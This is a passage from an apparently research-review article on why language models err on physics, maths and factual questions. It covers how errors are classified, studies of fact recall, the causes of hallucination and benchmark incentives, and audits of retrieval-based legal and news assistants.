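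Conceptual errors seem to make up a smaller share of stronger models' mistakes. In the figures from Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B made 325 conceptual errors and 105 mathematical or logical ones, while OpenAI's o3, which scored much better, made 147 and 116. In *PHYRD*, GPT-5.6 Sol got 21 parts wrong without tools, and only 2 of those errors were conceptual. But as models improve, researchers write harder problems to find their limits, and conceptual errors become more common again. A finding that models mostly fail on concepts therefore depends partly on which problems the researchers chose.

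The definitions may matter just as much. Arora and colleagues define a conceptual error as a failure to recall the concept, and they count application errors separately. In *PHYRD* the conceptual category covers any misuse of an object, assumption or formula, which includes much of what Arora and colleagues would call application. If we add their 15 application errors to their 34 conceptual ones, GPT-4 has 49 conceptual errors against 30 in computation, rather than 34 against 30.

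The ranking of error types on the MATH problems also depends on how the errors are classified. Yoshida and colleagues put the 77 inappropriate theorems under logic, which leaves 32 cases under mathematical knowledge, against 135 under arithmetic and algebra. If knowing a theorem includes knowing when it applies, the 77 belong under mathematical knowledge, which then has 109 cases. The 135 also include 31 cases of miscounting the elements of a set, which could equally be called reasoning errors. Moving those as well leaves 104 under arithmetic and algebra, slightly fewer than the 109 under mathematical knowledge.

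The error counts also depend on how markers chose one label for a solution with several errors. Arora and colleagues recorded only the first error they noticed, Gull and colleagues recorded the most fundamental one, and *PHYRD* gives conceptual errors precedence over the rest. These rules all tend to undercount calculation errors that occur alongside conceptual ones. Calculation errors were still the most common type in the engineering problems and in the unaided *PHYRD* runs, so that finding is fairly secure. Findings that conceptual errors were the most common are weaker, because the labelling rules could have contributed to them. We can't tell, for example, how many of GPT-4's 34 retrieval failures also contained algebra errors.

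### How far to trust the labels

The figures in the table are not error rates. Claude Sonnet 5 gave about 20 wrong answers to 2,250 engineering problems, and gpt-oss-20b gave about 335. Experts marked a sample of these wrong answers and found a conceptual fault in 5 of 19 from Claude Sonnet 5 and 18 of 40 from gpt-oss-20b. If the samples are representative, Claude Sonnet 5 made a conceptual error on roughly 0.2% of all problems and gpt-oss-20b on roughly 7%. These rates are more useful than the shares for deciding whether to rely on a model, and they differ far more in relative terms.

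The labels from Wang and colleagues deserve the least weight, even though they are by far the most numerous. GPT-4o assigned them after seeing the question, the reference answer and the model's response. It is one of the weaker models on these questions, scoring 22 out of 100. When Wang and colleagues used it to grade answers, its grades correlated only moderately with those of human experts (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement), while their own formula-matching score reached 0.90. The published counts for o3-mini and o4-mini are also identical in seven of the eight categories, which looks like a copying error.

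In one worked example, GPT-4o mislabelled an error made by o3. The question asks for the lifetime of a particle that decays into two identical lighter particles. The theory has an interaction term with strength μ, and because the two products are identical, the amplitude for the decay is 2μ. The decay rate depends on the square of the amplitude, which is 4μ². The model o3 took the amplitude to be μ, did everything after that correctly, and got a lifetime four times too long. In the terms used here, this is an application error, because o3 had the right theory but turned it into the wrong expression. GPT-4o classified this physics mistake as a mathematical or logical one, and suggested that the cause was probably a symmetry or phase-space factor. Symmetry was a reasonable guess.

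Gull and colleagues tested model markers more directly by planting 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct final answers and asking four language models to judge the steps. No model labelled more than about a third of the planted rules as errors. The researchers' automatic checks of the numbers caught none, because the numbers were right. If model markers miss false statements of this kind when the answer is correct, they will undercount the errors that a constraint on facts should prevent.

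Human experts are better, at least where someone has measured their agreement. The three readers of each engineering answer agreed very closely (a kappa of 0.91, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Neither Yoshida and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues report such a figure. Agreement also depends on how clear the categories are. A wrong sum is easy to recognise, but deciding whether a model failed to recall a law or misapplied it can require guessing how it reached its answer. The written solution may not even show what produced the answer, and finding that out requires a different kind of test.

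Finally, some apparent errors are mistakes by the people who set the problems. Of the 583 MATH answers, 15 were correct after all or had been marked against a faulty reference answer, and the engineering experts found nothing wrong in 7 of 137. This share should grow as models improve, because they will make fewer real errors while the mistakes in the answer key remain.

### How much of the 2023 pattern remains

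GPT-4 failed most of an entrance exam. On the engineering problems, which are also exam-style, six of the eleven newer models scored between 0.97 and 0.99. On the 43 research problems in *PHYRD* with a changed condition, GPT-5.6 Sol with tools got every part right in 34, and DeepSeek v4 Pro did so in 33. On well-defined problems, the best models no longer fail at the overall rate that prompted the 2023 question.

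The remaining failures still show the uneven quality that Arora and colleagues noticed. Each engineering template lists the intermediate values a solution should reach. In 55% of Claude Sonnet 5's few wrong answers, the model reached all of these values but got the final answer wrong. The pattern is similar in *PHYRD*, whose other 63 problems require models to derive a published result in several parts. Of the models' 315 answers to these problems, 133 were incomplete or partly wrong, and 78 of those missed just one part.

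Correct answers can also contain small calculation errors. Gull and colleagues had a program recompute the arithmetic that models displayed. It flagged at least one wrong calculation in 0.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's correct answers, 14% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 23% of Qwen3-235B's, though models that write out more arithmetic have more chances to make an error. An expert checked 189 of the flags and confirmed 171 as real errors. Many of the errors are probably harmless, because the program flags even a wrongly rounded last digit, but on a long task a later step may depend on the wrong digit.

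GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, got 31 parts of the published-result problems wrong. Seven were calculation errors and 4 were conceptual errors. In the other 20, the answer was incomplete or unsupported, for instance because the model stated a result without the derivation that the problem asked for. JEEBench had no category for this fault. A fact filter could pass such an answer, just as it could pass the solution that left out friction.

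## Experiments on recalling facts the model has learned

In 34 of the 100 solutions that Arora and colleagues marked, GPT-4 failed to bring up a concept it needed. The solutions don't show whether GPT-4 had never learned the concept or had learned it but failed to recall it. A model that never learned a concept needs more training data or a larger network, while one that fails to recall it may only need a better prompt or more thinking. Researchers have mostly studied this difference with trivia questions, because a question about a name or a date has one short answer that is easy to grade.

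### Stored facts and recalled facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a benchmark called WikiProfile to separate the two kinds of failure. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things in the order an article mentions them. For example, one article reports that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. A direct question asks for the item mentioned second, here the bassist. A reversed question names the bassist and asks for the band.

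Each fact has ten questions:

- Two give the model the article's opening, up to the point where the answer appears. One asks it to continue the sentence, and the other asks a question about the missing item.
- Four give no passage. Two are direct and two are reversed, each in a formal and a conversational wording.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the questions without a passage.

The model answers every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers. The model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It has *encoded* a fact if, without thinking, it passes at least one of the two questions that come with the passage. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four open questions that come without a passage.

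The passage recreates the context in which the fact probably appeared during training, so a model that can't complete the fact when given the passage probably hasn't stored it. The definition uses only the model's answers, unlike research that looks for the circuits behind factual recall.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without thinking, and sorted the facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models:

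| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

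Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, however, they failed to recall many of the facts they had encoded, amounting to 26% of all facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. By this measure, most of their errors came from failed recall.

Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of such facts in the models trained to think, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests thinking mainly helps a model recall what it has stored. If it worked by letting the model deduce the answer from other facts, it should have helped more with the unencoded ones. It also doesn't seem to work just by producing more varied guesses, because these models became more consistent across their eight answers. The Gemma models, which think only when prompted to, became less consistent.

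Rare facts are harder to recall even when a model has stored them. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking narrowed this gap from 21 points to about 12.

Reversed questions are also harder. Berglund and colleagues had found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't supply A when given B, and named this the reversal curse. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%. With thinking, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

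In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions and fail only at recalling it. But a model that sees "Love and Money" among the options can answer by recalling who the band's bassist was, which only requires the direct association. The result therefore shows that the model has stored the fact, but not that it has stored it in both directions.

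They also conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily get better at recalling them. In their figures for the Gemma family, however, recall seems to improve with size. The smallest model encoded about 14% of the facts and knew only 6% of those without thinking, while the largest encoded 76% and knew 47% of those. Recall failures make up a bigger share of the larger model's results mainly because it has stored more facts that it can fail to recall.

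### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four. These rules would make more facts count as encoded than as known even if all the questions were equally hard. If a model passed each question independently for 90% of facts, it would pass at least one of two questions for 99% of facts (1 − 0.1² = 0.99) and all four for 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). GPT-5's actual figures were 95% and 62%. The calculation overstates the effect, because a model that passes one wording of a question will usually pass the other, but it shows that the gap alone is weak evidence of a problem with recall.

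A fairer comparison uses only the two direct questions, on which GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of the facts it had encoded. The shortfall is about 35% when the reversed questions are also required, so that requirement accounts for about half of it. Some of the rest may reflect clues in the passage, which averages 116 words and could help a model guess, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the context.

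Their robustness checks make the measurements more trustworthy, but none of them varies the rule of one pass for encoding and four for knowing. Frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts when the pass mark rose from 50% to 99%. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Eight answers per question were enough to estimate the share of facts passed to within about half a percentage point, and the choice of wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

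The pattern of failures is better evidence that recall is a real problem. Of the facts counted as unknown to the larger models, only 15 to 30% had failed in both directions. In most of the other cases, the model could get from the band to the bassist but not back. It would be odd to say that such a model lacks the fact, since it can recall the fact from one question but not from the other.

### Supplying the first token

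In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, published in October 2026, Sok, Yeom and colleagues test recall by giving the model much less help than a passage provides. They put the first token of the correct answer, which might be "Bobby" for "Bobby Paterson", at the start of the model's response and let the model continue. They call this First-Token Cueing, after experiments in which people who can't quite produce a word often find it when they hear its first sound.

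They tested the cue on 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, with three sets of English trivia questions. The main results exclude one-token answers, because the cue would give away the whole answer. The cue corrected 22% to 49% of each model's errors, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 3,058 of 12,253 questions wrong. The cue corrected 47% of those errors but made 4% of the model's right answers wrong. A random token in the same position made every model worse.

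One objection is that the first token gives away part of the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing. Some results support this objection. Gemma 3 27B gained 20 percentage points from the cue on English questions but under 7 on Russian ones, where the first token is often a single letter and so reveals less.

Sok and colleagues answer the objection with what they call a crossed-cue control:

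1. They take questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's own likely choices.
2. They pair questions whose answers are of the same type, such as two places, and whose first tokens the model considered about equally likely.
3. They give each question its own first token and, in a separate run, its partner's.
4. They compare how confidently the model continues, measured by how concentrated its probabilities are on a few tokens.

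If the cue worked only by narrowing the options, the model should continue "L" for London as confidently as "P" for Paris. The four models tested continued the correct token more confidently in 60 to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore had some information about the right answer that they had not used.

This shows that the cue does more than give the answer away, but not how much more. The models still continued the wrong start more confidently in at least a third of the questions. A model might also favour the right start because it knows part of the fact, for example if it associates the event with France but hasn't stored the city. A separate comparison roughly indicates how many corrected errors involved stored facts. When Llama 3.1 70B reasoned through each question 16 times without a cue, it reached the right answer at least once for 62% of the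 errors that the cue had corrected, and for 47% of all its errors. Some of those right answers will have been lucky guesses.

First-Token Cueing can't be used to fix errors, because it requires knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose among the results by its own confidence. This helped only about as much as an ordinary search for likely answers. The model usually continued the right start more confidently than most alternatives, but less confidently than the wrong start it had produced itself. Sok and colleagues conclude that choosing the right start will need evidence from outside the model, such as a retrieved document.

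### Why a model guesses instead of saying it doesn't know

A model that fails to recall a name usually gives another name instead of saying so, in the same tone as a correct answer. Sok and colleagues found that uncertainty in Llama 3.1 8B was highest at the first token and dropped sharply afterwards, which helps to explain this behaviour. Once a model has written "Lon", the rest of "London" is easy to predict, and the finished text doesn't show that other names were almost as likely.

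*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models write a name at all, with one argument about the first stage of training and another about how developers test the finished models.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to match the probabilities of the text it sees. Text that mentions someone's birthday nearly always gives a date. A model that has never seen a particular person's birthday will therefore produce a plausible date, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

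The number of such errors depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model will meet those too. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. If s is 20%, there are 364 wrong dates for each person, N is 100 million, and δ is zero, then the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%, even though every training example is true.

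Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score.

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60 and makes no false statements. If it guesses, on average it scores 70 and makes 30 false statements. Developers who choose between versions of a model by such scores will prefer the one that guesses.

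Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 75%, this formula deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, although the paper lists 2. With a 3-point deduction, the 40 guesses in the example would gain 10 points and lose 90, so the model that guesses would score −20 and the one that admits ignorance would still score 60. Some exams for people already deduct marks for wrong answers, including India's JEE, the source of the JEEBench problems.

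Models differ in how often they give a wrong answer rather than decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

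Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that version's results page, at 68%. Its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was 54, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 thus ranks above Gemini 4 Carbon on accuracy but below it on net score. Kalai and colleagues describe this conflict, although a wrong answer may also come from a false belief that the model has no reason to doubt.

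At least one prominent ranking now gives models some credit for declining to answer instead of answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the firm's overall index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to a low hallucination rate. With those weights, Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 10.3 points from the benchmark and Claude Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4.

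### From trivia to theorems

A trivia question specifies the fact to recall, whereas a model solving the sliding-block problem has to recognize that it needs the law of friction before it can recall it. GPT-4 wrote that no general method exists for the differential equation in JEEBench, but it might have described the right substitution if asked about it by name. Tests like WikiProfile would count that as knowledge even though the solution failed.

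The laws in an exam are also much more common than most trivia. The friction law appears in many textbooks, so the argument about facts that appear only once hardly applies to it. The popular facts in WikiProfile are a closer comparison. When Gemini 3 Pro answered without thinking, it still failed to recall 15% of the popular facts it had encoded. Models usually think when they solve hard problems, which should make such failures rarer. An obscure lemma in a research problem is more like the rare facts.

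Reversed questions may also have a counterpart in mathematics. A textbook states a theorem's conditions first and then its conclusion, but someone writing a proof often knows the conclusion they want and has to find a theorem that gives it. If this is as hard for models as going from the bassist to the band, they will miss theorems that they could state correctly when asked. Neither Calderon and colleagues nor Sok and colleagues tested this. First-Token Cueing would be hard to adapt to proofs, because a step can begin in many acceptable ways, whereas "Bobby Paterson" has one obvious first token.

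Trivia questions also test only recall, such as naming the right bassist. Solving a math problem requires a model to recall the right theorem and then apply it.

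## Experiments and audits on using facts the model is given

A model doesn't need to recall a theorem that is in its prompt. On hard problems, supplying the relevant facts removes only some errors, which suggests that failed recall doesn't cause most of them. Models still misapply concepts they are given, and in one large experiment most models did worse with a mix of relevant and irrelevant papers than with no papers. Commercial tools that look up documents before answering make related mistakes, such as citing a real court case for the opposite of what the court decided.

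### Competition problems with theorems and hints

*CHAMP* (Mao, Kim and Zhou, 2024) tested how models use supplied facts on 270 problems adapted from a book on high-school mathematics competitions. The researchers annotated each problem with the concepts it needs (general facts, such as an algebraic identity) and with hints (tricks that help only with that problem).

One problem asks for all positive integers x and y with x³ + 3 = 4y(y + 1). The hint is to write x³ as a product of two factors involving y, which gives x³ = (2y − 1)(2y + 3). These factors are odd and differ by 4, so they have no common factor, and each must be a cube. The concept is the formula for factoring a sum or difference of cubes. It shows that no two positive cubes differ by 4, so the equation has no solutions, but someone who had only the formula might never find a place to use it.

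The concepts alone made little difference to the models' final answers. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 41.9% to 43.0%, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 58.1% to 57.0%. Hints alone raised accuracy to 51.9% and 62.2%, respectively. The models had probably learned most of these standard facts in training, so the difficulty was probably in applying them. This explanation fits a later test by Gull and colleagues, in which engineering equations barely helped the stronger models.

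However, supplied facts can improve a model's solutions without raising its final-answer accuracy. Mao and colleagues read the full solutions to about a quarter of the problems for each of four models. When GPT-4 received both concepts and hints, its share of fully correct solutions rose from 17.6% to 33.8%, while its share of right final answers fell slightly, from 54.4% to 52.9%. Many of the answers are easy to guess, since giving the most common answer of each type, such as "no" to every yes/no question, would score 33%. The supplied facts apparently replaced some lucky answers with soundly reasoned ones, though the comparison covers only 68 problems.

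Irrelevant facts did some harm. When Mao and colleagues swapped each useful concept for a random one from the same branch of mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 58.1% to 51.9%. The weakest models' scores didn't fall, probably because those models made little use of the concepts.

### Research questions with the papers supplied

The models in *CHAMP* are now old, and its concepts are short, standard facts. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, gave 14 newer models less familiar material. Their benchmark, DeR², asks questions from recent theoretical research under four conditions. The table gives the average score out of 100 and the scores of three of the models:

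| What the model receives with the question | Average | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the needed concepts | 75.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 72.4 |
| Relevant papers | 62.9 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| Relevant and distracting papers | 51.2 | 71.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |
| Nothing | 55.9 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 |

Doctoral students wrote the problems, each in their own field, from papers published between 2023 and 2025. For each problem, they wrote a question, its answer, the concepts it requires and the reasoning that connects them. They then chose papers from the source paper's references, including at least one that explains each concept and several on the same topic that contain none of the concepts. None of the chosen papers could contain the answer. Each problem comes with 6.5 papers on average.

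Having to find the concepts in the papers lowered the score by 12.5 points, from 75.4 to 62.9. Adding distracting papers lowered it by another 11.7 points, to 51.2. The models had the same instructions with and without the distracting papers, so the 11.7 points are a fairly clean measure of the effect of adding them.

The 12.5-point loss is harder to interpret, because the two conditions differ in more than the form of the facts. The prompt for the papers included instructions to open files one at a time and not to guess, while the prompt for the concepts included neither. Ying and colleagues also cut the middle out of any text longer than 30,000 characters, which may have removed passages the model needed. Some of the loss may therefore come from the set-up rather than from difficulty in reading papers.

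Even with the list of concepts, the models fell almost 25 points short of a perfect score. One failure was an application error on a question about how many equations a certain method in geometry produces for three given permutations. The supplied concepts described how the method builds its equations, but DeepSeek-V3.1 made up a rule instead. It counted the places in each permutation where a number is followed by a smaller one, and added the counts to get 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. It counted correctly, but the rule was wrong, and the correct answer is 7.

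### How hard the problems really are

The unaided average of 55.9 is surprisingly high, since Ying and colleagues screened the problems to exclude any that a model could solve from memory. The students tried each problem on an older model without internet access, such as DeepSeek-R1 or the Doubao chatbot. They kept the problem only if the model failed three times without the concepts and succeeded at least once in three tries with them. In most cases, the model also had to fail at least once with the concepts.

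Newer models may have more knowledge than the ones used for screening. Three failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time will fail three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The grading prompt may also have raised the average by allowing partial credit in steps of a quarter. The unaided score therefore measures what models can do with the knowledge they already have, which in this case is a lot.

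The screening also affects the top of the scale. The students discarded or rewrote most problems that the older model always solved when given the concepts, which ensured that the concepts would not always be enough. So the scores are a better guide to the differences between conditions than to how often models fail when they have the facts.

Ying and colleagues also had a model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, look for the needed concepts in the reasoning of five of the tested models. On average it found 28% of them when the models had only the question, 28% when they also had the relevant papers, and 69% when they had the list. The five models scored about 6 points higher with the relevant papers than without, even though the share of concepts found didn't change, so the papers must have helped in some way that this measure doesn't capture. A model may also have solved a problem by a route that the students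 hadn't listed.

The same model also sorted the errors into types, but these labels are weaker evidence. It was supposed to give at least one label to each of 50 wrong answers per tested model in each condition, but the published labels add up to only about 22 per model when the models were given the concepts. When the models were given the relevant papers, the most common labels were faulty reasoning (37 of 50 on average) and a missing core concept (34), while errors in numbers or notation were rare (about 3).

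### Why documents can make answers worse

With the distracting papers included, 12 of the 14 models scored lower than with no papers. All 14 did better with only the relevant papers than with none, so the distracting papers caused the drop. Ying and colleagues suggest that a model given documents often abandons a line of reasoning that would have worked from memory, then fails to build a new one from the documents.

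One of their examples suggests a simpler explanation: when a paper on a similar case contains a finished formula of the right form, a model may use it instead of working out the answer. The question asked for a formula that describes a black hole in a modified theory of gravity when matter is present. Gemini 3 Pro opened a paper on black holes in the same theory without matter. It noted that the derivation was missing from the shortened text, found the resulting formula in a later section, and gave that as its answer. The correct formula has an extra term for electric charge. However, the question did not specify the kind of matter, and only the list of concepts mentioned an electromagnetic field.

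Two models scored higher with the full set of papers than with none. GPT-5.2 rose from 65.8 to 71.1, and Gemini 3 Flash from 60.5 to 66.0. Adding the distracting papers to the relevant ones lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 0.3 points, compared with 9.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.1, and 14.6 for Gemini 3 Pro. So giving a model documents does not inevitably harm its performance, and the harm may be much smaller in models released since.

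### When the supplied text contradicts what the model has learned

The papers in DeR² add to what a model has learned, but a supplied text can also contradict it. A problem that sets g at 10 m/s² is a mild case, and a prompt that redefines π as 432 is a more extreme one. McKenzie and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were less likely to adopt redefinitions like this. Models that have learned the usual facts well may be worse at setting them aside.

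Using a new fact is harder when the answer also depends on old ones. Suppose a prompt says that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome and asks what language people speak around it. The model has to take the city from the prompt and the city's language from memory. If it relies on memory for both, it will answer French. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested models on artificial and real-world problems that combine several facts in this way. The models often used only their parametric knowledge, which is what they had stored in training. Further training on such problems did not reliably fix this and often damaged the stored knowledge.

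Making models always trust the supplied text would not solve this either. *Task Matters* (2025) compares tasks that depend on a supplied passage, tasks that depend on what the model already knows, and tasks that need no factual knowledge. When the passage contradicted the model's knowledge, every model did worse on the first two kinds. Models were less likely to follow an implausible passage, which helped on questions about the real world but is the wrong behaviour for questions about the passage.

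For the 2023 question, someone therefore has to specify which facts take priority as well as which are allowed. A system that blocked every fact outside the prompt would keep a model to the stated value of g, but it would also stop the model from using Newton's second law unless the prompt included it.

### Legal research tools

Many commercial tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Unlike the papers in DeR², these documents can be out of date, and the search can miss the relevant one. An audit of such a tool measures how often the whole system fails on realistic questions, which an experiment with hand-picked papers cannot do.

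*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) audited three legal research tools whose makers had advertised this technique as a remedy for false answers. One executive had said it reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In spring 2024, the researchers put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They published a plan with the questions in advance, so they could not later choose only the ones the tools got wrong. Legal experts marked the answers by hand, and another expert who independently marked 48 of them agreed with the original verdict 85% of the time.

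An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about one question in six, and Westlaw on a third. GPT-4, which had no documents to consult, hallucinated more often. Ask Practical Law AI avoided many errors by giving no usable answer. 62% of its responses were refusals or lacked citations, and only 19% were accurate. Among complete responses, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

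The definition covers two faults. The first is inventing a source, as when Westlaw described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. The second is citing a real source that does not support the claim. Westlaw cited *Robers v. United States* to claim that handing collateral to a lender counts as returning part of a fraudulent loan, when the Supreme Court had held the opposite. In another answer, it presented an announcement by the defendant as a decision of the court.

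A program can catch most invented sources by checking whether the document exists. But someone has to read and understand a real document to tell whether it supports the claim it is cited for. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", but Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case by a different judge.

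Citing a real source can also mislead a reader when the answer is true. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about the rights of suspects in police custody. They count this as a hallucination too, because the answer falsely claims that the case supports the statement.

They then compared the hallucinated answers with the documents that each tool had retrieved and estimated what contributed to the errors. An answer could have several causes:

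| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, and Westlaw had about twice as many of those as the others. Poor searches contributed to hallucinations on about 8% of all questions for Lexis+ AI, 7% for Westlaw and 6% for Ask Practical Law AI. Reasoning errors contributed on about 5%, 20% and 8%, respectively. Westlaw's extra hallucinations therefore seem to come mainly from how the model used documents that were often relevant. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances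 to be wrong.

The explanations for these errors are informed guesses, because the companies do not reveal exactly which passages the model received. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines. The key passage may have been missing from its prompt, or the model may have failed to use it. In DeR², researchers control what the model receives, so they can measure the effect of a distracting paper directly.

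The overall error rates may also be higher than lawyers would see in everyday use, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, including 70 on points of law that differ between courts or had recently changed. The tools have also changed since 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for this reason. The results show that looking up documents did not eliminate false answers in 2024, but they are weak evidence of how often today's products fail.

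### News assistants

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (2025), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, found similar faults in tools for the general public. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news. Each journalist told the assistants to use reporting from the journalist's own broadcaster where possible. The journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

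They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, in 31%, followed by accuracy problems, in 20%. The sourcing figure includes answers without any links as well as false or unsupported attributions, so it isn't a rate of false statements. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the others. Without Gemini, the average would be 18%. Accuracy varied much less, with significant problems in 18 to 22% of each assistant's answers.

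Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to Radio France" and then linked to a different outlet or to nothing. The BBC/EBU team suggest that Gemini may have been responding to the instruction to use a particular broadcaster, which it followed in its wording but not in its links. If so, the journalists' prompts caused some of these errors, and ordinary users would see fewer of them.

The assistants also made both kinds of error found in the legal tools. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all gave some links to pages that never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such links to its site would think it had quietly deleted articles. In other cases the page existed but did not contain the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called these "ceremonial citations", because they make an answer look well researched without supporting it. The BBC/EBU toolkit for developers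 lists invented sources separately from inaccurate attribution.

Some answers cited the right page but got its content wrong. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for not stopping fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity found no report on a Georgian broadcaster's site that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The lack of a report did not justify that conclusion, and checking the cited documents for false statements would not have caught the error.

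The assistants did better when the facts were simple and stable. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Death tolls change from one report to the next, and Yle noted that assistants often combined articles from different dates. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions individual broadcasters added.

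The BBC had run a smaller test on the same four assistants in December 2024. Among the answers the BBC rated, the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, even though the first test used paid versions of three assistants and the second used free ones. The questions and definitions were not identical, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The broadcasters hoped to repeat the study regularly, according to DW's page on *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The 2025 figures describe products that are now well over a year old.

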